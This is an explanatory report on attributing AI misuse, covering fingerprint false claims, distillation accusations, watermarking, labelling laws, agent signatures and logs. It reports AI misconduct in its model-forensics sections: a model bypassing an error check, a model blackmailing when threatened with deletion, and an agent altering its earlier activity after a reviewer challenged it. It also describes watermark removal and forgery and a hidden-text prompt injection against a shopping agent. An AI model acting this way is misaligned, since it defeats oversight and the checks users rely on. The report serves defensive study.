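Requiring developers to register their test inputs, with a date, before the disputed model exists would stop someone from inventing a fingerprint after studying a rival's model. Liu and colleagues' false claims succeeded even with this safeguard, because they needed only data similar to the rival model's training data, not access to the model itself. A stricter cut-off for a match would make false claims harder, but more real copies would go undetected.

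These experiments used image classifiers, so the success rates may not apply to chatbots. But *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that false claims also work against three newer methods, and proposes a design intended to resist them. Accusers have less room to cheat with LLMmap, because it puts the same public questions to every model. When a match relies on planted answers, a court could ask a neutral expert to try the secret prompts on a range of unrelated models, and give the match little weight if several respond the same way.

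### When one model learns from another

Developers routinely use distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation also transfers style, which can mislead an investigator even when nobody intends to deceive.

Sun and colleagues measured the effect by training the basic versions of Llama and Gemma on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two models' replies apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained one copy of Qwen on Llama's replies and another on Gemma's, and could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, so the replies showed which model each copy had learned from.

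A resemblance between two models doesn't show whether one learned from the other, or which one did. When DeepSeek was left out of the candidate models, the classifier assigned 76.0% of DeepSeek's replies to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained partly on machine-written text. Both could have picked up similar patterns from a third model, or from ChatGPT's writing on the public web.

American laboratories' accusations against Chinese ones in 2026 relied instead on provider logs, which link requests to the people sending them without any comparison of the finished models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. According to Miller (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models*, the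 company based the accusation on matching internet addresses, account metadata and signs of shared infrastructure.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That is about 1,160 exchanges per account, or roughly 20 a day if spread evenly over two months, which a busy human user could easily match. The individual accounts may have looked unremarkable, so the case depends on how well Anthropic linked them to one another and to Alibaba.

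The US government took up the accusation in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, names the same four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI, and judges that the Chinese government was likely aware. It says the companies reached American models through cloud providers, resellers that hide customers' details, shared premium subscriptions, and proxies known as "transfer stations". Government backing makes the accusation more credible, but the public can't tell how much the agencies relied on the laboratories' own logs.

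None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its report. After the June accusation, the Chinese newspaper Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. He called distillation common practice and the charge an attempt to hold back competitors (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is common, but its complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. In his reply, Tian does not address whether those accounts existed.

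Logs can show that somebody collected Claude's answers, but not what they did with them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector. Comparing the models' weights would not show this either, because a distilled model need not reuse any of Claude's. The best evidence would be the accused companies' training data, which they have little reason to hand over.

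If the accusations are true, a harmful message that reads like Claude's could also come from a distilled model that Anthropic did not train and cannot switch off. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but they may well keep some of its style. Questioning the system might not identify the source. If a Chinese service forwards some of its customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some of the eight replies LLMmap collects could come from Claude and the rest from the service's own model. Anthropic could check its logs for the forwarded questions, but the logs would not include the other model's answers.

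## Watermarks in AI output: SynthID and the labelling laws

A watermark, a signal that the provider deliberately adds to a model's output, can be much stronger evidence of the output's source than a resemblance in writing style. Whoever holds the watermark's key can estimate how often ordinary text would pass the detection test by chance. Style is a by-product of training, and nobody can calculate in advance how often another source would write the same way. The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark what their systems generate since 2 August 2026, and watermark evidence is becoming common. It usually points to a company but doesn't identify the person who used the model.

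### How a key leaves a trace in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing at random among the likely candidates. The red-green scheme, which Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, credit to Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), tilts those choices:

1. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary into a favoured "green" part and a "red" part. The split changes from one token to the next.
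2. The software slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. If only one token makes sense, the model will still almost always choose it, whatever its colour.
3. The detector later uses the key to rebuild each split and counts the green tokens.

The detector then calculates

z = (s − gT) / √(g(1 − g)T),

where s is the number of green tokens, T is the total and g is the green share of the vocabulary. Unmarked text should contain about gT green tokens by chance, and the bottom line measures how much that number normally varies. With T = 200 and g = 0.25, the detector expects 50 green tokens, give or take about 6. If it finds 90, z is about 6.5. An unmarked text would reach 90 less than once in a billion times, provided that its tokens behave independently. Repetitive text breaks that condition, because a repeated phrase gives the same result each time.

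The score falls quickly in shorter passages. Keeping false positives to 1% requires a z of about 2.3. If 45% of the tokens are green, as in the example, a 50-token passage scores 3.3 and a 20-token passage only 2.1. Editing also lowers the score. If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens with unmarked ones, about 70 will be green and z falls to 3.3. The actual drop is larger because each split depends on the preceding text, so changing one word can also alter which of the following words count as green.

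### Google's tournament and OpenAI's budget

The red-green scheme makes some words more common than they would otherwise be, so a strong mark can make the writing worse. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this by choosing each token through a knockout tournament. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) and *MirrorMark* (2026) both explain the steps:

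1. The software draws candidates using the model's normal probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. Three rounds need eight candidates, and m rounds need 2^m.
2. The key and the preceding words determine a score for every word in each round.
3. In each match the candidate with the higher score wins, and chance settles ties.
4. The winners meet in the next round under new scores, until one token is left.

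Suppose there is one round, the scores are 0 or 1, and the model is equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey". Half the time the two candidates are different words. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins all of those matches and its probability rises to 75%. With the scores reversed it falls to 25%, and with equal scores it stays at 50%. The average over the four possible pairs of scores is (75 + 25 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 50%, the same as without a watermark. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates Google's theorem that the average matches the unwatermarked probability for any starting probabilities and any number of rounds.

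The chosen word still tends to have a high score, averaging 0.625 in the example, against 0.5 in text written without the key. The scores for 200 such choices would therefore total about 125 instead of 100. *TextSeal* (2026) measures this surplus with a z-score like the one above, which would be about 3.5 here. More rounds add evidence. *TextSeal* avoids Google's trained detector partly because that detector learns from one particular collection of texts. A court might also prefer the z-score, since an expert can explain where its error rate comes from.

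Google tested whether watermarking affects quality by watermarking some of Gemini's live traffic and comparing users' ratings of nearly 20 million responses. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates showed no statistically significant difference. Anthropic uses a version of the same watermarking method for Claude.

OpenAI chose a different design, textGrain, which it announced on 5 October 2026. The Chinese journalist 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*, illustrates it with a model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". One kind of key raises the chance of "warm" to 70% and another lowers it to 30%, but either word remains possible. A budget limits how much of the model's randomness the key can use up.

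Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that the basic form of this design is harder to detect in heavily edited text than some older schemes. Suppose that, in a text of n tokens, the share of tokens that still carry the mark and the chance that the model picks a token other than its most likely one both shrink as n^−0.3. Each would be about 6% at 10,000 tokens. No test could then reliably detect a textGrain mark as the text grew longer, but a test could still detect the older Gumbel-max mark. The theorem describes a trend in very long texts, so it gives no detection rate for an ordinary email.

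### Marks in pictures and signed notes in files

SynthID marks pictures and video by altering pixels, and audio by altering frequencies, too slightly for people to notice. The mark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. Signed metadata, by contrast, is a separate record attached to the file. Under the C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) standard, the software that makes or edits a file can record what it did and sign the record cryptographically. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether it has changed since.

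A forger would normally need the company's signing key to fake the metadata, but anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot or changing the file format. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the reason for using both metadata and a watermark. The metadata holds more information, and the watermark may survive when the metadata is lost.

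*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports results from Google's published test of its image watermark. A variant for outside partners was still detectable in 99.72% of images after the most damaging of a range of alterations, with 0.1% false positives, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. Google ran the test itself, and its public detector may use a different version. The detector's FAQ warns that heavy compression and editing reduce accuracy and that false positives can occur in very rare cases.

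Very rare errors can still affect many people. Google reports a million verification requests a day. If half of those files carried no mark, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 500 wrong matches daily. Each match is also weaker evidence when few of the files people check are marked, because a larger share of the matches are then wrong.

### Who marks what, and who can check

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, describe the widest recent changes. The position in December 2026 is roughly this:

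| Company | Text | Other output | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models worldwide, including through the API and cloud partners | C2PA on supported files | Text: eligible regulators, police, media, researchers and others, plus some businesses. Files: anyone |
| Google | Gemini | SynthID on images, video and audio | Images, video and audio: anyone who signs in |
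| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, in a rollout that began in October; optional for API customers | SynthID and C2PA on images, SynthID on audio | Text: approved researchers and expert organisations. Images and audio: anyone |

Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao also put SynthID in generated media, and Google's public detector recognises marks from both companies and from OpenAI. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that the detector will cover Apple's models "soon". Meta marks images with C2PA metadata and a watermark, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). On 2 December, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* described the French company's own text watermark, with detection rates of 91–95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

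The gaps in OpenAI's coverage matter for tracing because a fraudster outside the EU who uses ChatGPT will normally get unmarked text, and one who pays for the API has no reason to turn the watermark on. Anthropic marks text everywhere because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region.

None of these text marks identifies a user. Anthropic's mark indicates that Claude was probably involved, and the company says that neither the mark nor the key contains anything about a person, an organisation or a chat. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, so it could not have distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from the research prototype at Hugging Face, even if all of OpenAI's internal models had used textGrain.

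*MirrorMark* describes SynthID as a "zero-bit" mark, one that can only be present or absent, and proposes a scheme that encodes a message. The message could in principle be an account number, though encoding one would take more text than showing that a mark exists. Providers would also have to accept that anyone with the decoder could link a dissident's leaflet to an account as easily as a fraudster's email.

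A company's name still helps an investigator, because it shows whose logs to ask for. If the fake news from the banned user in Bangladesh had carried the Claude mark, Anthropic could have searched its logs for the articles, though the mark itself could not have shown which of the 29 accounts produced each one.

The watermark could also help test the allegation that some Chinese services secretly forward requests to Claude. Forwarded answers from supported Claude models would carry the watermark, and a long sample of replies might reveal it. A model trained on watermarked text may also pick up a faint trace of the mark, so investigators would have to allow for this kind of distillation.

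### How much editing a text mark survives

OpenAI's own results show that text watermarks are fragile. On psychology texts, with a false-positive rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones. 樊 reports that in another test on 400-token texts, the detection rate was 92% before editing, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after they replaced 25%. A fraudster who replaces that many words, or has another model do it, will usually escape detection.

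Researchers disagree about how well SynthID-Text survives rewriting:

- *SAMark* (2026), with false positives at 1%, reports detection rates of 99–100% at best, but mostly between 23% and 59% in its harder tests. Against stronger attackers, the rate fell from 23.8% to 10.4%.
- *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) found much worse results. The detector recognised only 20% of the marked texts to begin with, and paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 it had recognised. That leaves about 0.3% of all the marked texts. An earlier study that it cites measured detection rates of 49.8% after a paraphrase and 23.2% after translation.
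- *Vaporizer* (2026) found SynthID much tougher. Its most successful paraphrasing tool got only 14% of texts past the detector, and translation did worse than that.

The texts, paraphrasing tools and detector settings probably explain much of the difference. A detector with a low cut-off catches more rewritten text but also flags more human writing, so a survival rate means little without the false-positive rate. The 20% starting rate in the forensic test suggests that its texts or settings suited SynthID badly. That rate shouldn't be generalised to every use of the method, but investigators can't choose texts that suit the detector.

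In the forensic test, the detector also flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts (5.4%) after they were paraphrased, although none had ever carried a watermark. With so few texts, the true false-match rate could plausibly lie between 3.0% and 9.7%. Even the lower figure is three times the 1% false-match rate that developers often use in their own tests. A writer who had reworded an article with some other tool might therefore be mistaken for a user of a watermarked model.

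### Why no mark can survive everything

*Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2023 paper by Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues, argues that "strong" watermarking is impossible. They call a mark strong if nobody without the key can remove it unless they noticeably lower the quality of the output. Their proof assumes that the attacker has two things:

- a way to judge whether an altered answer is still as good as the original;
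- a way to make small random changes that often preserve the quality, and that can eventually lead from any good answer to almost any other.

If an attacker keeps changing the text and keeps only the changes that don't make it worse, it gradually drifts from the original until it is close to a random choice from all the good answers. Only a few of those answers can carry the watermark, because otherwise the detector would constantly flag text that was never watermarked. The watermark is therefore very probably gone. The attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works, and the model that makes the changes can be weaker than the one that wrote the text.

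Both assumptions are plausible for an email or a short essay, which many models can judge and reword. They are less plausible for a long technical report, where an attacker may not notice that a change has introduced an error. They could also fail for a problem with only a few correct answers, because small changes may not lead from one correct answer to another, though such answers leave little room for a watermark anyway. Watermarks can still be useful, because the theorem concerns people who try to remove them, and many people who misuse a chatbot will paste its answer unchanged.

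People who want to remove watermarks don't have to build their own tools. InfoQ reports that a free removal program gained thousands of followers on a code-sharing site in less than a day. The program strips metadata and hidden characters, and rewrites passages to disrupt statistical marks. It is easy to check that the metadata is gone, but the number of followers isn't evidence that the rewriting works.

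### Forged marks

A forged mark could make a provider look responsible for text that its model never wrote. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed that attackers without the key could forge text marks for under $50, with more than 80% success on average. They mainly studied red-green schemes, so the figure may not apply to SynthID-Text or textGrain. Their results do show that a secret key alone can't guarantee that a mark is real.

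Someone who wants to embarrass a provider may not need to forge a watermark. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and that a translation by Claude is fully marked because Claude chose every word. If a person writes a libellous article and has Claude translate it, the translation will carry a genuine watermark even though the accusations came from the person.

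A person can also alter marked text. Changing one number in a 400-token answer about medicine could turn a safe dose into a fatal one, and the watermark would almost certainly remain, because OpenAI's detector still found most marks after changes to 10% of the words. The provider could use a log of the original answer to prove that its model gave the safe dose.

Restricting access to detectors makes forgery harder in one respect, because an attacker who can test thousands of drafts can find out which ones pass. OpenAI says it keeps the text detector off the public web because of false positives and missed marks, and Google bans automated bulk checks on its portal. But if a detector flags a writer's article, the writer can't easily repeat the test and must rely on the company or an approved organisation to do it.

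### Short text, code and open weights

A text watermark needs word choices that don't affect the meaning much. In Anthropic's example, the word after "Principia" in a title has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't change it. OpenAI found substantially lower detection rates for mathematics than for psychology. Text that a model proofreads is also difficult to watermark, because the model may choose only a handful of the words.

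Watermarks are of limited use in hacking cases because a model has few free choices when it writes code, except in comments and some names. According to InfoQ, repetitive code and configuration files may also produce false positives, because a small set of recurring terms can match the key by chance. A watermark might help more with a phishing email than with the malicious program attached to it, but the email may be too short. InfoQ reports problems with texts under 60 tokens.

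A customer's settings can also weaken the mark. Anthropic warns that several older models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, may not mark their text reliably if the customer has changed the settings that control randomness. One group in CrowdStrike's October report used both models, but it was active between May and August, mostly or entirely before Anthropic extended watermarks to them.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for watermarking because the watermark is usually added by the software that picks each token, and anyone who runs the weights can use software without that step. Google has published its text watermark for use with open-weight models, which helps deployers who want to comply. A developer can instead train a model to produce marked text by itself, as with a planted fingerprint, but the operator can then remove the mark by training the model further or paraphrasing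 its output. A missing mark would not show that the text came from an open-weight model, since it could also have come from a hosted model without a watermark or from a person.

### What the labelling laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking methods must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 50, so developers of open-weight systems can have the same duty, but someone misusing such a system can ignore the marks the developer supplies.

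The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply. Its announcement, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), describes the code as voluntary, though the duties in the Act are binding. Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190. Information Age lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have agreed to the code, and notes an exception for very short text.

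Article 50 also requires organisations that use AI to disclose deepfakes and some published text. The duty for text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A fraudster's private email falls outside this disclosure duty, even when the provider had to watermark it.

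The European rules are meant to tell people that content is artificial. SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes their aim as reducing the risk of deception. The Act's recitals mention fraud and impersonation, but Article 50 doesn't require a mark to name the provider, the model or the user. A mark that said only "made by AI" could satisfy the article's wording. Current text watermarks identify a company mainly because each company holds its own key.

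California's AI Transparency Act comes closer to tracing. It took effect in the same week as the European duty, after the legislature postponed it from January. It covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users and requires a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they create. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The provider must also offer the public a free detection tool.

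With those details, an investigator could ask the provider for the record of a particular image. The Act doesn't require the mark to name the user, and it bars the public tool from revealing personal information found in the content. The Act also doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't help trace a fraudulent email or a malicious script. From January 2027, large online platforms must check what people post for standard provenance data and show users what they find, which should make the data less likely to be lost as content moves between sites.

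China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, also cover text. They require visible or audible labels in many cases, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. They encourage but do not require digital watermarks. Platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and warn readers about content that is, may be or appears to be AI-generated. The rules also address framing directly by banning people from maliciously removing, altering or forging labels.

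One Chinese provision does concern individual users. A provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. Police could use those records to trace a harmful video to an account. The provision applies only to people who ask for an unlabelled copy, not to someone who crops the label out of an ordinary video.

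## Agent identifiers, signed requests and preserved logs

A watermark can help trace text a model wrote, but an agent that books a flight or deletes a database may leave no text to test. Researchers and internet companies want agents to identify themselves as they act and the companies that run agents to keep usable records. Some agents already sign their requests to websites. Most of the other proposals exist only as papers or prototypes.

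### An identifier for each session

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each "instance" of a system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The same model can behave very differently in different sessions, because a user may have given it harmful instructions or an outsider may have hijacked the agent.

The deployer would issue the identifier, since it starts the sessions. One part would name the system and change whenever the underlying model changed, and the other would be unique to the session. The identifier would link to a description of the system, a list of its past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that the agent created or that created it. It would usually omit the user's name, though the deployer could keep a private database matching identifiers to accounts.

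In the paper's main example, somebody tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents to make the calls, perhaps through several deployers. Each sub-agent gives its identifier to the phone company, which stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police take the identifiers to the deployers, probably with a warrant, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. According to the paper, though, police could probably trace internet addresses instead, so the identifiers might only save time. A scammer could also run the agents without a deployer, unless the phone company refused calls from agents without identifiers.

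In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose making users traceable by verifying a person's or company's legal identity and linking it to the agent, much as a registry links a licence plate to a driver. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The paper leaves open how this would work for agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, describes a proposed credential that names both an agent and its owner.

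An attacker could steal any of these identifiers. The 2024 paper warns that an attacker's agent could pose as someone else's, and that the innocent user might lack the expertise to show what had gone wrong. It therefore advises investigators not to rely on an identifier alone. Misattribution can also happen without theft. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, agents could reuse credentials that earlier agents had left behind, according to an alert from the law firm Lowenstein. A record of those credentials could have led an investigator to the wrong session.

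### How a website checks a signed request

The most widely used mechanism, Web Bot Auth, identifies a company rather than a session. It replaces the easily copied line of text that crawlers use to identify themselves. Google's Gary Illyes says faking Google's web crawler takes 30 seconds (Rijo 2026, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*).

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the draft standard. In the usual case it works like this:

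1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, the company's software adds three lines to the request. They contain a signature made with the private key, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the company's site.
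3. The website that receives the request fetches the public key from that site, and stores it for later visits.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key. If it is valid, somebody with the private key signed the request, and the website can log the company's address as the visitor's identity.

A shop can learn from a valid signature which company to ask about a visit, but not who was using the agent, which version of which model was running, or whether the user had authorised the request. Meunier and Major advise against giving individuals their own keys, because websites could use the keys to track them.

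The signature may also be weak evidence of what the agent did. If it covers only the name of the website, anyone who captures it can attach it to a different request to the same website until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, and Cloudflare, the internet company where Meunier works, suggests about a minute. Unless the agent's company adds a further step, the signature also leaves out the body of the request, which often contains the details of an order. Somebody could therefore alter an order without invalidating the signature.

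If a thief steals a private key, the company can only remove the matching public key from its site. Other websites may keep accepting requests signed with the stolen key until they refresh their stored copies of the public key.

A website that checks signatures carelessly could blame an innocent company. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key on fraud.example and uses it to sign a request to an online shop, which stores the key. The fraudster then signs a second request with the same key but gives the address agent.example. If the shop's software searches its stored keys without checking where each one came from, it will accept the signature and blame agent.example. That company can't detect this, because nobody has contacted its site. The draft therefore requires websites to look up the key and its address together.

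### Who signs, and what a missing signature means

Cloudflare proposed the system in May 2025, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. By then several large companies were using it, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Amazon signs the browser traffic of agents on its Bedrock service. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises websites to keep checking network addresses by default. Meta began signing some requests from Muse, its personal agent, around 12 October without announcing it. Jérôme Segura of the security company DataDome, who noticed the change, was still seeing relatively few signed requests at the end of the month (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

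As long as companies sign only part of their traffic, investigators can use a valid signature to link a request to a company, but they can't rule the company out because a signature is missing. An unsigned scan that gives Google's name could come from Google or from an impostor like those GreyNoise found.

One company's signature can also cover a huge number of users. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) says that servers see only the intermediaries, not the users behind them. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a newer addition, the Hashed User ID, which lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. The website could block a fraudster without blocking the agent's other users, but it would still need the agent's company to identify the fraudster.

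Criminals will not sign their requests if they can avoid it. Meunier and Major accept this and say their protocol is for honest programs that want websites to recognise them. The 2024 identifier paper suggests that services could limit how fast agents without identifiers can act, which would give honest users a reason to identify their agents. But most web requests, including those from ordinary people, carry no signature, and Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is not evidence of evasion. Such limits are easier to justify on a service that only software uses, because they don't turn people away.

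In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends refusing software that identifies itself as an agent but has no signature. But an agent working inside a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer, so Loosemore also recommends safeguards for important actions, such as a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation and a way to undo the result. These can reduce the harm even if nobody identifies the agent.

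Signatures should be more useful for tracing accidents, because a company that expects no harm has little reason to hide its agents. If OpenAI's servers had signed the requests to the German wiki and the wiki had kept the signatures, researchers would not have had to infer the source from the timing of visits. Signatures would have helped less at Hugging Face, where the agents worked from a hijacked program.

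### Reconstructing an unauthorised purchase

Once a victim knows which company to ask, the company still needs records that explain what happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping three kinds:

- activity logs, which include the user's prompts, the web pages the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the times;
- system documentation, which includes the exact version of the model, its settings and recent changes;
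- information about the agent's tools, such as which accounts it could use and what was in a shopping basket before and after it acted.

Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy a $60 printer cartridge, and a shop charges her $1,260 for the cartridge and a laptop. The records might answer her questions as follows:

| Question | Record | Finding in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent placed the order? | Signed request in the shop's log | The company that runs her agent |
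| Did she ask for a laptop? | Her prompt | She asked only for a cartridge |
| Was it already in her basket? | Basket contents before and after the session | The basket was empty beforehand |
| Why did the agent add it? | Pages the agent read, and its reasoning | Hidden text on a seller's page told agents to add a laptop, and the agent treated this as part of the order |
| Should the company's software have stopped this? | Filter logs and the record of recent changes | The filter missed the text after an update the week before |
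| How could the agent pay? | Its permissions and credentials | She had saved a card without a spending limit |

These findings point to whoever planted the text, and perhaps to a company that tested its update badly. The conclusion could change if a single record showed that the woman had put the laptop in her basket the previous evening, because the agent would then have paid for everything it found there. The activity log might not show this, since it may not cover her earlier sessions.

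She would also have to complain in time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. If she noticed the charge after five weeks and nobody had flagged the session, a company with the same policy might already have deleted her prompt and the text of the seller's page. Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage altogether. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent can make purchases or do other things that could cause serious harm.

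### Mistake or deliberate breach

Even a complete log may not explain why a model acted as it did, which is what *model forensics* tries to find out. A post on the Alignment Forum, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, calls a harmful action a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent. The post treats a model's motives as simple factors that help explain its behaviour across many situations, which avoids assuming that it thinks like a person.

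Investigators read the model's reasoning for possible explanations, then rerun the task with one thing changed. In the laptop case, they could delete the hidden text and rerun the purchase many times. If the agent stopped ordering laptops, the text was very probably the cause.

In the post's main case study, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot, to add an automatic error check to a software project and then save its work. The project already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model broke its instructions by getting around the check instead of fixing the errors.

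The researchers tested whether the model was avoiding the work. When they reduced the number of errors, it cheated less often. When they described the situation and asked what someone else should do, it never recommended leaving the errors, so it had probably not misunderstood the task. They then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it wanted to hide its cheating, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after cheating, but it did not. They concluded that the model was lazy, with no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that it might have recognised the test or found it confusing.

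The post lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 was threatened with deletion and blackmailed the people responsible in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The cases were selected to argue against assuming bad intent, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour has an innocent explanation.

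Even if the model made a mistake, its deployer may be to blame for giving an unreliable agent too much access. If the model broke the rules knowingly, the company has more to fix, because the model may find a way around a simple filter. Lowenstein notes that whether an agent understood it was acting on real systems may affect how investigators judge the company's supervision, but does not settle the legal question of intent.

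These tests require the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Live websites may have changed since then, so investigators may have to simulate them. In the UK institute's July test, the model's provider gave investigators only summaries of its reasoning, which may be less faithful than the original.

### Keeping logs honest and private

Developers have poor incentives to share what their logs reveal, and Ezell and colleagues add that uncertainty about liability can discourage them from documenting incidents at all. An agent may also change the evidence. In the July test, an agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless after a human reviewer challenged it. Lowenstein advises companies to consider keeping independent logs that nobody can alter.

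In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. The company could hide a change by recalculating every later code, so it has to send the latest code regularly to an outsider, who can keep it without seeing any conversations. The method can't reveal an event that the company never logged, or an entry that was false when the company wrote it.

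*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a working prototype that checks the operator's identity with biometrics and produces cryptographic proof of which program ran and what it did. This could stop someone from secretly substituting another program, but it would not explain why a model made a particular choice.

An outside custodian of the logs could keep a company from deleting them, but private conversations could then leak from the custodian as well as the company. OpenAI came closest to this arrangement when it let outside researchers read its agents' records after the Hugging Face attack, but it kept custody of the records.

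Traceability can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that governments could force deployers to reveal users' identities, and warned in 2025 that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Ezell and colleagues propose putting only redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller ones on request. This would limit who reads a conversation, though the company would still have to store it.

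A legal minimum for how long companies must keep records would stop them from choosing a shorter period that suits them. China has a narrow rule of this kind, which requires companies to keep records of unlabelled content for six months. Courts and reporting laws can compel companies to disclose records, but only those that still exist.

Anthropic's experience shows that developers may need to keep logs for months. In July 2026, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs and found that its models had reached the production systems of three organisations, none of which had noticed. Lowenstein dates the earliest case to April, so a 30-day limit would have erased the evidence. Anthropic could keep these records without exposing customers' conversations because the records came from its own tests.

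## Whether naming hackers has reduced hacking

Governments have publicly accused foreign hackers for more than a decade. After the United States charged five Chinese army officers, Chinese hackers broke into far fewer American companies for a time. North Korea and Russia kept attacking after similar accusations. Governments usually combined these accusations with sanctions, seizures or diplomacy, so the effect of naming alone is hard to isolate.

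### The fall in Chinese intrusions

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies to steal trade secrets. According to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), the United States had never charged foreign government personnel over commercial cyber espionage before. The officers came from the unit that Mandiant had exposed a year earlier. According to *Attribution by Indictment*, prosecutors attached each man's photograph and known aliases to the indictment and put the photographs on "wanted" posters. The men were in China, and none of them has stood trial.

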